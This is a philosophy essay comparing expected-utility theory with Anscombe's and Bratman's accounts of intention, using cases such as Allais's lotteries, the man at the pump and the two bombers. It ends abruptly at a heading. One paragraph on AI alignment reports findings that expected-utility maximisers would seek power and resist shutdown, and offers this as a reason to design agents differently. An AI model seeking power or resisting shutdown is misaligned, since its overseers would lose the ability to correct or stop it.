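# Practical rationality without utility maximisation: Anscombe, Bratman and the design of AI agents

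## What expected-utility theory claims about action

Practical rationality concerns what people do and intend rather than what they believe. The best-known account of it is expected-utility theory, according to which a rational agent chooses the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by their probability. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists use the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in its discussion of rival theories, still describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which is rationality in choosing means to one's ends.

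Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Anscombe and Michael Bratman, describe action differently from expected-utility theory, in terms of what a person intends, what she has already planned and what she knows about what she is doing. It is hard to say whether they contradict the theory, because people have used its mathematics to make several different claims.

### Expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in its part on expected utility, works through a small example. A walker must decide whether to take an umbrella, and she thinks rain 60 per cent likely. Being dry with her hands free is worth 10 to her, being dry but carrying the umbrella is worth 5, and getting wet is worth 0. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

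- taking the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- leaving it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So she should take it. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes in a way that represents an agent's preferences, as 10, 5 and 0 represent hers.

The advice changes if staying dry with free hands is worth 8, staying dry with the umbrella 4 and getting wet 2. The walker still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, at 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4 for taking it. Ranking the outcomes is therefore not enough to settle a choice under uncertainty, because the sizes of the gaps between them also matter.

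Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, measured those gaps using lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She can have either Bangkok for certain or a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and the chance of Cardiff is adjusted until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when that chance is three quarters, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up a scale that has Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, so the scale doesn't give an absolute quantity of value or allow one person's numbers to be compared with another's.

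Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians meant pleasure or happiness by "utility". For most contemporary decision theorists, a higher utility means only that the agent prefers the outcome, and that preference can be entirely unselfish. A parent who would die to save a child can have a utility function, so the fact that people care about others is not an objection to the theory.

### The four axioms and what they prove

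Measuring utility by lotteries takes for granted that people value a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944) did without that assumption. They started from an agent's preferences and placed four conditions, or axioms, on them:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
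- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her preferences, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does after someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third option.

Each of these rules is open to dispute. Many philosophers deny that reason demands completeness, since a sensible person may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or to reach the age of sixty. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in asking only that she could fill such gaps without breaking the other rules. The usual defence of transitivity is the money-pump argument, on which a trader with circular preferences would pay for a series of trades that left her with what she had at the start. Continuity seems wrong when one of the outcomes is death, because few people think they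 would accept any risk of dying in return for ten dollars. But most of them would accept the small risk of being killed while crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar note.

The most famous counterexample is to Independence, and the French economist Maurice Allais published it in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prize depends on the ticket and on the lottery the agent has chosen.

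| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose L2, the certain $2,400, over L1, and many of the same people choose L3 over L4. No utility function fits both choices. If we set the utility of $0 at zero, as the arbitrary starting point allows, preferring L2 to L1 requires that 0.34 × u($2,400) exceed 0.33 × u($2,500), and preferring L3 to L4 requires the reverse. Yet people who choose this way can give a reason. It seems foolish to risk leaving with nothing when a good prize is certain, but much less foolish when they will probably leave with nothing anyway.

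Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that she likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Conversely, preferences that match some expected-utility ranking always satisfy the axioms. This representation theorem takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage (1954) used a richer set of axioms to derive both a probability function and a utility function from preferences alone.

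The theorem leaves open whether a rational agent must obey the axioms, and whether an agent who obeys them has anything like the utility function in her head. Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that one can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller, though it is still a machine. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain plan would do it, yet he prefers, and so chooses, the course that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, but these no longer match his beliefs and desires.

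One reply is that the theory was never about agents' thought processes. A reference article also titled *Decision Theory* says that maximising expected utility is a way of assessing the results of a decision procedure, and that rational agents need only act as if they maximised. That is a fair answer to the cash machine case, but it means the theory can no longer claim to explain why anyone does anything. Another survey, *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, rates representation theorems as the most compelling arguments for maximising, because they derive it from weak and plausible constraints. The derivation is sound, but it supports maximising only to the extent that the axioms are already plausible. Meacham and Weisberg would prefer decision theorists to defend their norms as moral philosophers do, by weighing the arguments for and against and checking the norms against considered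 judgements about cases.

### Beliefs and desires

The belief-desire model, an older picture of action, makes it tempting to treat the two functions as a description of the mind. On this model, we explain what a person did by citing something she wanted and a belief about how to get it. For example, she bet on the Broncos because she wanted to win money and was confident that they would win.

Expected-utility theory uses probabilities to represent the strength of a person's beliefs and utilities to represent the strength of her desires, and combines them to evaluate each action. This is a considerable improvement on the simple model, which has no rule for conflicts between desires. Someone who wants both leisure and professional success can give each its weight and pick the action that does best by all her desires taken together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*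 treats this inclusion of all a person's ends as the main attraction of the maximising view.

The model also contains only beliefs and desires, which together determine the choice except in ties. An intention that someone formed last week can affect her choice only by having changed what she now believes or wants. Meacham and Weisberg observe that emotions have no separate role either, even though many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. A defender can reply that disgust is one more thing with a utility. That may be right, but the reply is so easy to give that it is suspect.

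### Three claims under one name

The first claim people make with this mathematics is descriptive, that people do at least roughly maximise expected utility. Much of economics rests on it. It does poorly as a general description, since psychologists from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky onwards have found many everyday choices that it predicts wrongly. Computer scientists who try to infer what people want from what they do often use a softer version called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of a constant times its expected utility. With the constant at 1, the walker in the first umbrella example takes the umbrella about 73 per cent of the time. This model allows for random mistakes but not for the systematic ones that the psychologists found, such as choosing differently when someone words the same options as losses instead of gains.

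The normative claim is that rational agents must maximise expected utility. Evidence that people fail to do so does not refute it, just as people's mistakes in addition do not refute arithmetic. Its support comes from the axioms and from an argument about the long run. By the laws of large numbers, someone who takes the same gamble many times will very probably have an average gain close to its expected value. But people choose a career or a spouse a few times at most, and it is not obvious why a long-run average should govern such rare choices.

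The third claim concerns artificial intelligence. Researchers in AI alignment, the project of making AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values, have traditionally assumed that sufficiently advanced systems will behave as expected-utility maximisers, and many have made such maximisers their design goal. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute both the forecast and the design goal in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. The forecast relies on the normative claim and on a further premise, that intelligence brings rationality with it. Even if that premise is true, no feasible computation finds the choices that the axioms require for a large class of utility functions, so a capable system might have to choose in some other way. Theorists have also shown that maximisers with a wide range of utility functions would seek power over their surroundings and resist shutdown, which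 is a reason to design something different if possible. A person could consistently believe that advanced systems will tend towards maximising and that engineers ought to prevent it.

In AI, the theory usually takes the form of a Markov decision process (MDP), which models choices over time. An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action in a given state leads to each possible next state, and a numerical reward at each step. The optimal agent follows the rule for choosing actions that maximises expected total reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the past, including the agent's earlier decisions, matters only if the designer has included it in the state.

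### Why almost any behaviour can count as maximising

Any agent can be described as maximising utility if we assign a utility of 1 to the complete history of what it did and 0 to every other possible history. This is true of a saint, a gambler and, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, an "agent" that does nothing at all.

Whether a utility function fits the Allais choices depends on who describes the outcomes, and when. The contradiction arose because $0 was treated as the same outcome in L1 as in L3. A defender of the theory can say that the two differ, because the outcome in L1 is "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400", which carries a regret that an ordinary $0 lacks. Giving that outcome a lower utility removes the contradiction. The defender can treat circular preferences in the same way, by including in the description of each option the alternatives that were available when the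 agent chose it.

Sometimes the redescription is correct, since people do feel regret. But a redescription is always available, which makes the descriptive claim nearly impossible to refute. The claim is also a poor source of predictions, because countless utility functions fit everything a person has done so far but imply different future choices. Sharp predictions need a further assumption about what the person cares about, for instance that only the money matters to her, and Allais's choosers refute that assumption. The normative claim suffers too, because telling people they ought to maximise gives them no advice if nothing they could do would count as failing to maximise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on practical reason makes this point.

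Decision theorists have answered in two ways. John Broome and others restrict how outcomes can be described. Two outcomes count as different only if it is reasonable to care about the difference, or only if treating them as different gives the simplest account of the agent's attitudes as a whole. Francesco Guala accepts that every agent fits the theory and uses it to organise what we know about someone's beliefs and desires, not to judge whether she is rational. The restricted theory makes claims about how to act and can therefore be wrong, whereas Guala's version avoids counterexamples by giving up those normative claims.

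A person may keep to her plan when a better option comes along. A defender of utility theory can account for this by adding "having kept to my plan" to the outcome and giving it a value. To use such a case against the theory, a critic has to show that the addition misdescribes what the person cared about, or that it merely restates her choice without explaining it.

### Anscombe and Bratman

Anscombe, a British philosopher and student of Ludwig Wittgenstein, asked in *Intention* (1957) what distinguishes intentional actions from a person's other bodily movements. Her answer appeals to the reasons the agent could give if asked why they were acting, and to the agent's knowledge of what they are doing, which doesn't come from observation. Her question matters to the descriptive claim when people use that claim to explain what acting for a reason is, because a utility function might predict every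 movement a person makes without showing what makes some of them intentional.

Bratman, an American philosopher, argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions are states of mind in their own right, and that people with limited time and attention need them as parts of larger plans. On his view, a reasonable person reasons from what she has already decided unless something gives her cause to reconsider it, rather than working out at every moment which action is best. This calls into question the normative claim as well as the descriptive one. It also became relevant to the claim about AI once computer scientists began to write programs that store intentions separately from beliefs and goals.

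## Anscombe's man at the pump: what makes an action intentional

In 1956 the University of Oxford gave Harry Truman an honorary degree. Anscombe, who taught there, publicly opposed it because she thought Truman had committed murder when he ordered the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. One defence of him was that he hadn't killed anybody and had only signed a piece of paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, she worked on intention partly because she opposed the view of action behind such defences.

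Anscombe (1957) developed her view in *Intention* using an invented case. A man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house with drinking water. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow, deadly poison. The party chiefs who live in the house with their families control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner has told the man at the pump about the poison and explained that good men will probably come to power if the chiefs die.

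The man is moving his arm up and down, and as he does so his muscles contract and substances form in his nerve fibres. He is also casting a shadow that looks like a face on some rocks, making the pump click in a rhythm, filling a cistern and poisoning a household. All of these descriptions are true, but he is doing only some of these things intentionally.

### The question "Why?"

Anscombe proposes that an action is intentional if a certain question "Why?" applies to it, the one that asks for a reason for acting. This is nearly circular, because "reason for acting" is about as obscure as "intentional", so she identifies the question by the answers it can take. Someone who knocked a cup off a table may give a cause, saying that he thought he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. A killer who says "He killed my father" also mentions something in the past, but he gives a reason. Anscombe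 locates the difference in the ideas of good and harm, which are part of revenge but not of being startled.

A person can reject the question "Why?" by saying "I was not aware I was doing that", or that the movement was involuntary, like the jerk people sometimes feel as they fall asleep. Saying "For no particular reason" doesn't reject the question, just as "none" is a valid answer when someone is asked how much money he has in his pocket. But if that were the only answer people ever had, Anscombe argues, there would be no such question and no such thing as intentional action.

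A person may be aware of what he is doing under one description but not under another. A man may know he is sawing a plank without knowing that the plank is oak or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of Oedipus, who with one blow struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally. Philosophers therefore say that actions are intentional "under a description".

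If someone keeps asking the man at the pump why, his answers put four of the descriptions in order:

- A: moving his arm up and down
- B: working the pump
- C: filling the cistern
- D: poisoning the people in the house

The man moves his arm to operate the pump, operates the pump to replenish the water supply, and replenishes the water supply to poison the people in the house. Each answer to the question "Why?" describes what he is already doing in light of wider circumstances, so Anscombe counts one action with four descriptions. The shadow his arm casts and the clicking of the pump are not part of this series of means and ends. If someone asked about them, he would say he hadn't noticed or didn't care.

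The questions can go on past D, since the man is poisoning the chiefs so that better men will govern. But nobody is governing better yet, and at some point he stops reporting what he is doing and starts reporting what he hopes for. Readers disagree about where that point is. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, counts the change of regime as the outermost layer of the action and leaves only the hoped-for utopia beyond it, because the man has no working idea of how the change would bring about the utopia. *Anscombe’s Intention*, a course page from God and the Good Life, includes saving the lives of the regime's victims among the things he does intentionally. The exact point doesn't matter much. A pumper who knows about the poison but carries on only because pumping is his job foresees the deaths without intending them, though he can't make this true just by telling himself so.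 If the poisoner is paying him specially to pump poisonous water, he intends the poisoning, because it is how he earns the money.

In Savage's version of expected-utility theory, an act is an assignment of an outcome to each possible state of the world, so A, B, C and D all pick out the same act, as they do for Anscombe. But the theory leaves out the order among them. Suppose that two men each value the wage for pumping at 3, the deaths of the chiefs at 2 and the effort at −1. Each gets a utility of 4 from pumping and 0 from staying at home. One pumps for the wage and is glad that the chiefs will die, and the other pumps to kill them and is glad of the wage. They have the same utilities and probabilities and do the same thing, but they would give different answers to the question "Why?".

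A court would want to know which of the men was pumping in order to kill, even if that difference in intention never affected their choices. A utility theorist may reply that such a difference is not worth a theory, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict what the men will do.

### Knowing what one is doing

The man at the pump can say what he is doing without looking. Anscombe calls this knowledge without observation, and she thinks it extends beyond the movement of his limbs to the filling of the cistern, which happens at a distance. She rejects the view that he knows only his intention in this way and has to look to find out whether water is reaching the house, because that view reduces what he does to an inner act of willing. The only sense she could give to "willing" something was the one in which she might stare at an object and will it to move.

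Her alternative begins with a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. At the end the two lists may be identical. But suppose the man's list says butter and he comes home with margarine. His mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd to correct it by changing the list. If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list and he should correct it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares intentions to an architect's blueprints, and beliefs to sketches of a building that already exists.

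Practical knowledge, in Anscombe's sense, is like the shopper's list. The agent knows what is happening, but he doesn't get this knowledge from what is happening. He brings about what he knows, and if events fail to match it, the mistake is in the performance. Anscombe also considers a man who directs a building project by sending orders, without being able to see it. He knows what is being built as long as the workers follow his orders, but if they don't, it is not clear what he knew. Many readers have concluded that practical knowledge is to some extent independent of what happens. Ozaltun argues against that reading and takes Anscombe literally when she says that the agent knows what is happening.

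Donald Davidson, the American philosopher who became Anscombe's main opponent on these matters, gave an example that appears to show that a person can do something intentionally without knowing that he is doing it. A man presses heavily as he writes, intending to produce ten legible carbon copies. He doesn't know whether he is succeeding, and he isn't even confident that he is. Yet if the tenth copy is coming out legible, he is certainly making ten copies intentionally.

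Some of Anscombe's defenders make the weaker claim that the writer knows he is pressing hard and is doing that intentionally. This gives up too much, because Anscombe claimed that the man at the pump knew he was filling the cistern, not just that he was moving his arm.

Michael Thompson has a better reply, based on what it means to be in the middle of doing something. A woman can be crossing a road even if a car then stops her from reaching the other side. Similarly, an ordinary writer is making ten copies, and knows that he is, even if his first attempt is failing, because he will go over the tenth sheet again or make another copy if he finds it too faint. If he has only one attempt and no idea whether it will work, Thompson thinks his success is more like winning a lottery, which nobody does intentionally.

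That deals with the ordinary writer. It is less convincing for a basketball player who makes half her shots. She has one attempt and doesn't know that she will score, but if the ball goes in, she has scored intentionally. Anscombe seems to be right that people usually know what they are doing when they act intentionally, but wrong to make that knowledge a condition of every intentional action.

Utility theory can easily describe the writer and the basketball player, because it allows degrees of belief. The writer gives success a probability of perhaps 0.6 and judges that pressing hard is worth the effort. But the theory takes some practical knowledge for granted. The walker who worked out whether to take her umbrella assigned a probability to rain, but not to deciding to take the umbrella and then failing to. Her options were things she could simply do, and would know she was doing.

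### Reasoning that ends in action

The four descriptions can also run in reverse order. The man wants the chiefs dead. Poisoned drinking water would kill them, filling the cistern would get it to them, and working this pump would fill the cistern, so he starts to move his arm. Anscombe says this is the order Aristotle described as practical reasoning, and that she noticed the two were the same only after reaching her own results. In one of Aristotle's examples, a man reasons that dry food is good for men and that here is some dry food, and he eats it.

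The reasoning starts from something the man wants, but "I want to be healthy" is not one of its premises. He shows that he wants health by using a premise about healthy food as a ground for eating, much as a person shows that she believes the premises of a proof by relying on them. There must also be some distance between what he wants and what he can do now, or he would have nothing to reason about.

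Anscombe holds that practical reasoning ends in an action, though philosophers still disagree about this. Some hold that all reasoning ends in belief, so that practical reasoning yields only a judgement about what one ought to do, and something else has to produce the action. Others think it ends in an intention. Anscombe objected to treating the practical syllogism as a proof that one ought to do something, because that would make it ordinary reasoning about a special subject. By her standard, the walker who works out that taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 4 has so far only learned a fact about her options. Most utility theorists would answer that the numbers represent her preferences, and that a person who prefers to take the umbrella will, other things being equal, take it.

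The reasoning also only has to find a means that will do, not the best one. Millgram discusses Anscombe's example of someone who wants to avoid a car crash. He can give up driving or drive defensively, but he can't do both. If his premises required an action in the way that the premises of a proof require its conclusion, they would require incompatible actions. So they can show at most that an action would get him what he wants.

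For a similar reason, new premises can defeat practical reasoning, whereas a valid proof stays valid when premises are added. A man who has concluded that he should sell his car may remember that he would hardly see his friends without it, and then he no longer has good reason to sell. Anthony Kenny later proposed a logic for such cases, in which good practical reasoning preserves satisfactoriness as a proof preserves truth. A plan that satisfies one want may not satisfy both that want and another.

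With expected-utility theory, unlike Anscombe's account, we can calculate how likely a crash must be before the man should sell his car. Suppose a year of seeing friends is worth 10 to him and a serious crash is worth −500. If driving brings a 1 per cent chance of a crash each year, keeping the car is worth 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 5, compared with 0 for selling it. At a 3 per cent chance, keeping it is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so he should sell; the threshold is 2 per cent. A pair of practical syllogisms, one for selling and one against, contains no such threshold. The calculation requires a single scale for friends and broken bones, and it is unclear where he would get one, though he would be foolish to ignore it if he had one.

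Anscombe thought it absurd to set practical reasoning out in full as a record of what passes through people's minds. She claimed only to describe an order that is there when people act with intentions. Utility theorists similarly hold that rational agents need only act as if they maximised utility, so Anscombe can't object that nobody calculates utilities in their head.

### The saucer of mud

Anscombe asks her reader to imagine telling someone "I want a saucer of mud". The listener will ask what it is for. If the speaker replies that it isn't for anything, the listener will try to find out what is desirable about it. Perhaps the mud is a symbol, or is delightful in some way, or the speaker wants something to call his own. If every such suggestion is wrong and the speaker insists that he just wants it, the listener will not understand him, and may wonder whether he wants anything at all.

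Anscombe uses the term "desirability characterisation" for an answer that shows what is desirable about a thing. Once someone has given one, it makes no sense to ask "What for?" again. In Millgram's example, a man at an amusement park is queueing to buy a ticket, buying the ticket to ride the roller coaster, and riding the roller coaster because it is fun. Fun is the point of riding, not a further thing he does by riding. We can still ask what sort of fun it is, but somebody who asks why anyone would want to have fun has not understood the answer.

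*On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes Anscombe as saying that a man must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good". He can be wrong about whether the thing has that good in it, but what he has in mind must really be one of the many forms of good, though not necessarily a moral one. Anscombe allowed that even Satan's "Evil be thou my good", in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, makes sense if he can say what is good about evil, for instance that it keeps his will free and unsubmissive. No form of good compels anyone to want it, so two people who understand each other perfectly may want different things.

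The man who wants a saucer of mud can satisfy all four axioms of expected-utility theory. He can give the saucer a utility of 10 and everything else 0, and give up his house for it. Many economists regard this as a strength of the theory, because it spares them from judging other people's tastes.

The American philosopher Warren Quinn later described a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he finds turned off. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, and he doesn't mind silence. His choices fit a utility function, but the disposition by itself gives him no reason to turn on a radio, and it is hard to see why acting on it efficiently would be rational.

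One objection is that people do want things in which they see no good. Someone in a rage may want to smash a plate, and a depressed person may see clearly what is good about getting up and not want to do it. The depressed person is no problem for Anscombe, who never claimed that seeing a good produces a want. The person in a rage is harder to explain. She could say that there is relief in smashing the plate, but that answer is about as easy to give as the utility theorist's reply that disgust at cockroaches is one more thing with a utility, and it is just as suspect.

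A utility theorist could also add Anscombe's requirement to the axioms. Broome's restriction, which treats two outcomes as different only if it is reasonable to care about the difference, is already a step in that direction. But then the original axioms would no longer cover all of practical rationality.

### Davidson's objection

Davidson knew decision theory well, having run experiments on it with Patrick Suppes in the 1950s. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) he agreed with Anscombe that an action can have many descriptions and be intentional under only some of them. He disagreed about what connects an action to the reason for it. In his account, a reason consists of a favourable attitude, such as a desire, towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. For example, each of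 the two men at the pump has two reasons to pump, to earn a wage and to kill the chiefs. To say that one of them pumped *because* he wanted the chiefs dead is to say more than that he wanted them dead and pumped. Davidson couldn't see what this "because" could mean unless the reason caused the action.

The argument persuaded most philosophers in the field, and it suits expected-utility theory, which assigns strengths to the beliefs and desires that Davidson takes to be causes. But Davidson also showed that causation by a belief and a desire isn't enough to make an action intentional. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire gave him a reason to loosen his grip and caused it to loosen, but he didn't loosen it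 intentionally. Davidson concluded that reasons must cause actions in the right way, and despaired of spelling out what that way was. Anscombe replied in a later essay that even when a belief and a desire cause something that matches their content, this doesn't make it an intentional action.

Anscombe had a more general reason for not treating an intention as a separate item that somebody adds to a movement. If it were one, it is hard to see what would stop him from adding any intention to any movement, so that chopping vegetables could be part of enlisting in the army. Millgram, who is sympathetic to her, concedes that this argument doesn't work on its own. An intention that steers what a person does will fit what he does, so the argument gives Bratman, who takes intentions to be mental states, no reason to worry. Millgram thinks the intention is the form of the action, meaning the way its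 layers fit together. There may be mental states that produce this form, but he leaves those to cognitive scientists. That division of labour is defensible, but it still leaves the meaning of the "because" unexplained.

### Larger actions in progress

People often explain an action without mentioning a desire, as when someone says she is breaking eggs because she is making an omelette. In *Life and Action* (2008), Thompson argues that this explanation relates what she is doing to something larger that she is also doing and has not yet finished. He argues that "because I want to make an omelette" explains the egg-breaking in the same way, when the omelette is less far along. Moran and Stone have a similar idea, according to the review of *Essays on Anscombe's Intention* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. They think that to express an intention is to explain what is going on by fitting it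 into a "whole-in-progress".

He extends the idea to the parts of an action. Suppose a man intentionally pushes a stone from one end of a path to the other. He pushes it to the halfway point, and before that to the quarter point, and he does both because he is pushing it to the far end. The same is true of any shorter stretch. So every intentional action has smaller intentional actions as parts, and there is no first movement for a mental state to set off.

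This fits the climber well. His grip loosens, but he is not engaged in getting rid of the other man, so the loosening is not part of anything larger that he is doing. For Thompson, one of the two men at the pump is poisoning the household and pumps as part of that, while the other is earning his wage. Davidson would surely ask what makes only the first man engaged in the poisoning, and a natural answer is that the two men are moved by different desires. Thompson would reject the question, because he holds that being engaged in an action is more basic than being moved by a desire. Neither side has an argument that the other must accept.

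The review of Moran and Stone raises a separate difficulty. A person may intend to do something next month and do nothing about it in the meantime, or ever. There then seems to be no action for the intention to explain. The belief-desire model also has trouble with this case, since it doesn't include intentions.

Candace Vogler's *Reasonably Vicious* (2002) concentrates on the order of the steps in an action. She calls this order calculative, meaning that one step is taken for the sake of getting another done; it needn't involve arithmetic. The last step is the end in both senses, the point at which the person stops and the purpose of the whole. An action with this order is open to criticism when a step doesn't lead to the next. But a wicked person can get all of the steps right, and Vogler thinks that such a person need not be irrational. Expected-utility theorists agree, but they would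 also ask whether some other use of the afternoon would have had higher expected utility. Vogler doesn't ask this, because for her the man at the pump has done what he set out to do once the cistern is full and the chiefs are dead.

### Means or parts

Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, agrees with Vogler that practical reasoning has a fine-grained order but denies that this order is calculative. When someone builds a toy house out of blocks for fun, laying each block is, in Sylvan's view, part of building the house rather than a means to it. Buying the blocks and clearing a space on the floor are preconditions that come before the building starts, so they are not means either. If even this step-by-step activity contains no means, it isn't obvious where to look for them.

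In Sylvan's other example, someone wants to respect a friend's privacy and so decides to knock before entering. Knocking is itself respecting her privacy on this occasion, not a means of bringing about more respect for privacy. Sylvan concludes that actions hold together because people do things for the sake of values, many of which call for respect or appreciation rather than promotion.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "means". Vogler says that calculative reasoning can trace how parts relate to a whole as well as how causes relate to effects. Sylvan quotes her on this but prefers the narrower, everyday sense of "means". The privacy example raises a problem for the utility theorist whichever sense we use. The theorist can list "privacy respected" as an outcome and give it a value. Sylvan accepts that this is a possible model of the choice from the outside, but objects that it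 misdescribes how the person was thinking.

Sylvan also argues that a person who regards her action purely as a means is alienated from it, and that no rational requirement could demand this. The examples are writing a funding bid in which one sees no value, and doing factory work only for the pay. People often do have to push themselves to do such things, but someone who has a painful tooth out sees no value in the extraction itself and is not incoherent. The man at the pump is in the same position if he takes no satisfaction in killing and wants only to end the regime. His case also clearly includes a causal step, since the chiefs have to drink the water before it can kill them. Sylvan has shown that much practical reasoning moves from wholes to parts, but not that all of it does.

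### Whether utility theory answers a different question

A utility theorist can accept most of Anscombe's account by saying that she asked what makes an action intentional, whereas utility theory concerns which option to choose. Anscombe made nearly the same distinction. Millgram reports that she assigned to ethics, "if there is such a science", the question of whether a person must prefer a greater good to a lesser one. She offers no method for choosing between giving up driving and driving defensively. The utility theorist needs agents who have options and know what they are doing when they take one, and could borrow her description of them.

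Someone who uses expected utility to explain why people act cannot make this division. The two men at the pump have the same utilities and probabilities but act for different reasons, so these do not determine their reasons. Adding "having killed the chiefs on purpose" to the outcome and giving it a value records the difference between the men but does not explain it.

Anscombe's account may also conflict with the claim that a rational agent must choose the best option. A man who wants to get to the market sees that a bus goes there and gets on it. By Anscombe's standards he has reasoned well, even if another bus is faster. A utility theorist will say that he didn't care about the few minutes or that comparing timetables wasn't worth the effort, and usually one of these will be true. If neither is true, and he knew about the faster bus and wanted to arrive sooner, then he had a second want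 that the slower bus failed to satisfy, and this defeats his reasoning on Anscombe's account too. The two accounts differ when the slower bus has a view of the sea and the man has never settled how many extra minutes he would accept for it. Anscombe can say that he has good reason to take either bus, whereas the utility theorist has to say that he has a rate for trading minutes against the view but hasn't found it yet, or that he ought to adopt one.

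## Bratman's two bombers: intentions as parts of plans

The man who pumps poisoned water only because pumping is his job foresees the deaths in the house but doesn't intend them. Bratman (1987) examined the difference between foreseeing and intending using two bomber pilots. Both want to help win a war by weakening the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, because killing the children in it will terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows his bombs will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. He has worried about this a great deal, but has concluded that destroying the plant will help the war effort enough to outweigh the children's deaths.

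On the common-sense view, Terror Bomber intends the deaths as a means to victory, while Strategic Bomber only expects them as a side effect. According to the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic moral theology, this difference could make Strategic Bomber's raid permissible and Terror Bomber's wrong. Hills (2007), in *Intentions, Foreseen Consequences and the Doctrine of Double Effect*, uses Bratman's account of intention to defend the doctrine. Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, argues against it and reports finding no experimental evidence for the intuition that the two raids differ morally. Bratman says in a passage reprinted in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* that his main interest was in the psychology. He wanted to know what is true of Terror Bomber but not of Strategic Bomber if only Terror Bomber intends the deaths.

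### What intending the deaths involves

Terror Bomber still has to work out how to kill the children. He needs to know when the school is full and which bombs would bring down the roof. Strategic Bomber must solve similar problems about the plant, but he isn't looking for a way to kill anybody.

Intending a result also rules out plans that would prevent it. Suppose each pilot could order a troop movement that would help the war effort but lead the enemy to evacuate the school. Terror Bomber can't consistently plan both the troop movement and the raid, but Strategic Bomber can.

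Terror Bomber's intention also guides what he does in the air. If the children run to a shelter, he will turn to follow them, whereas Strategic Bomber will fly on to the plant.

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, draws the same distinction in a harmless case. A man who is going to run a marathon knows it will wear down his sneakers, but he doesn't think about how to wear them down. He does think about how to reach the track by nine o'clock. He wants neither result for its own sake, but he intends to be there by nine because it is a means to running the race.

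Strategic Bomber weighed the children's deaths together with the raid's other effects and decided in favour of the whole package. If people intend whatever they decide on, he intends the deaths after all. Rozeboom's *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation* compares two ways of avoiding this conclusion. Gilbert Harman denied that the decision covers the whole package, while Bratman denied that people intend everything they decide on. Bratman's answer seems better, because it would be evasive of Strategic Bomber to say that he never decided to go ahead even though the children would die.

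A utility theorist can predict how the pilots will behave without mentioning intentions. Terror Bomber thinks the enemy will be weaker if the children die, and Strategic Bomber thinks only the loss of the plant matters. They therefore disagree about how likely victory is if the children escape, and this disagreement is enough to explain why only Terror Bomber would chase the children.

Di Nucci considers two pilots with the same beliefs. Each thinks that killing the children would weaken the enemy, as would destroying the plant, and knows that he can't do one without the other. Di Nucci asks how one of them could intend the deaths and the other not. His target is the doctrine of double effect, but the question also bears on Bratman's claim that intentions are states of mind in their own right. If two people could have the same beliefs and desires and still intend different things, the claim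 would be true. But these pilots are a poor test, because it is natural to suppose that both would intend both results.

### Two equally good options

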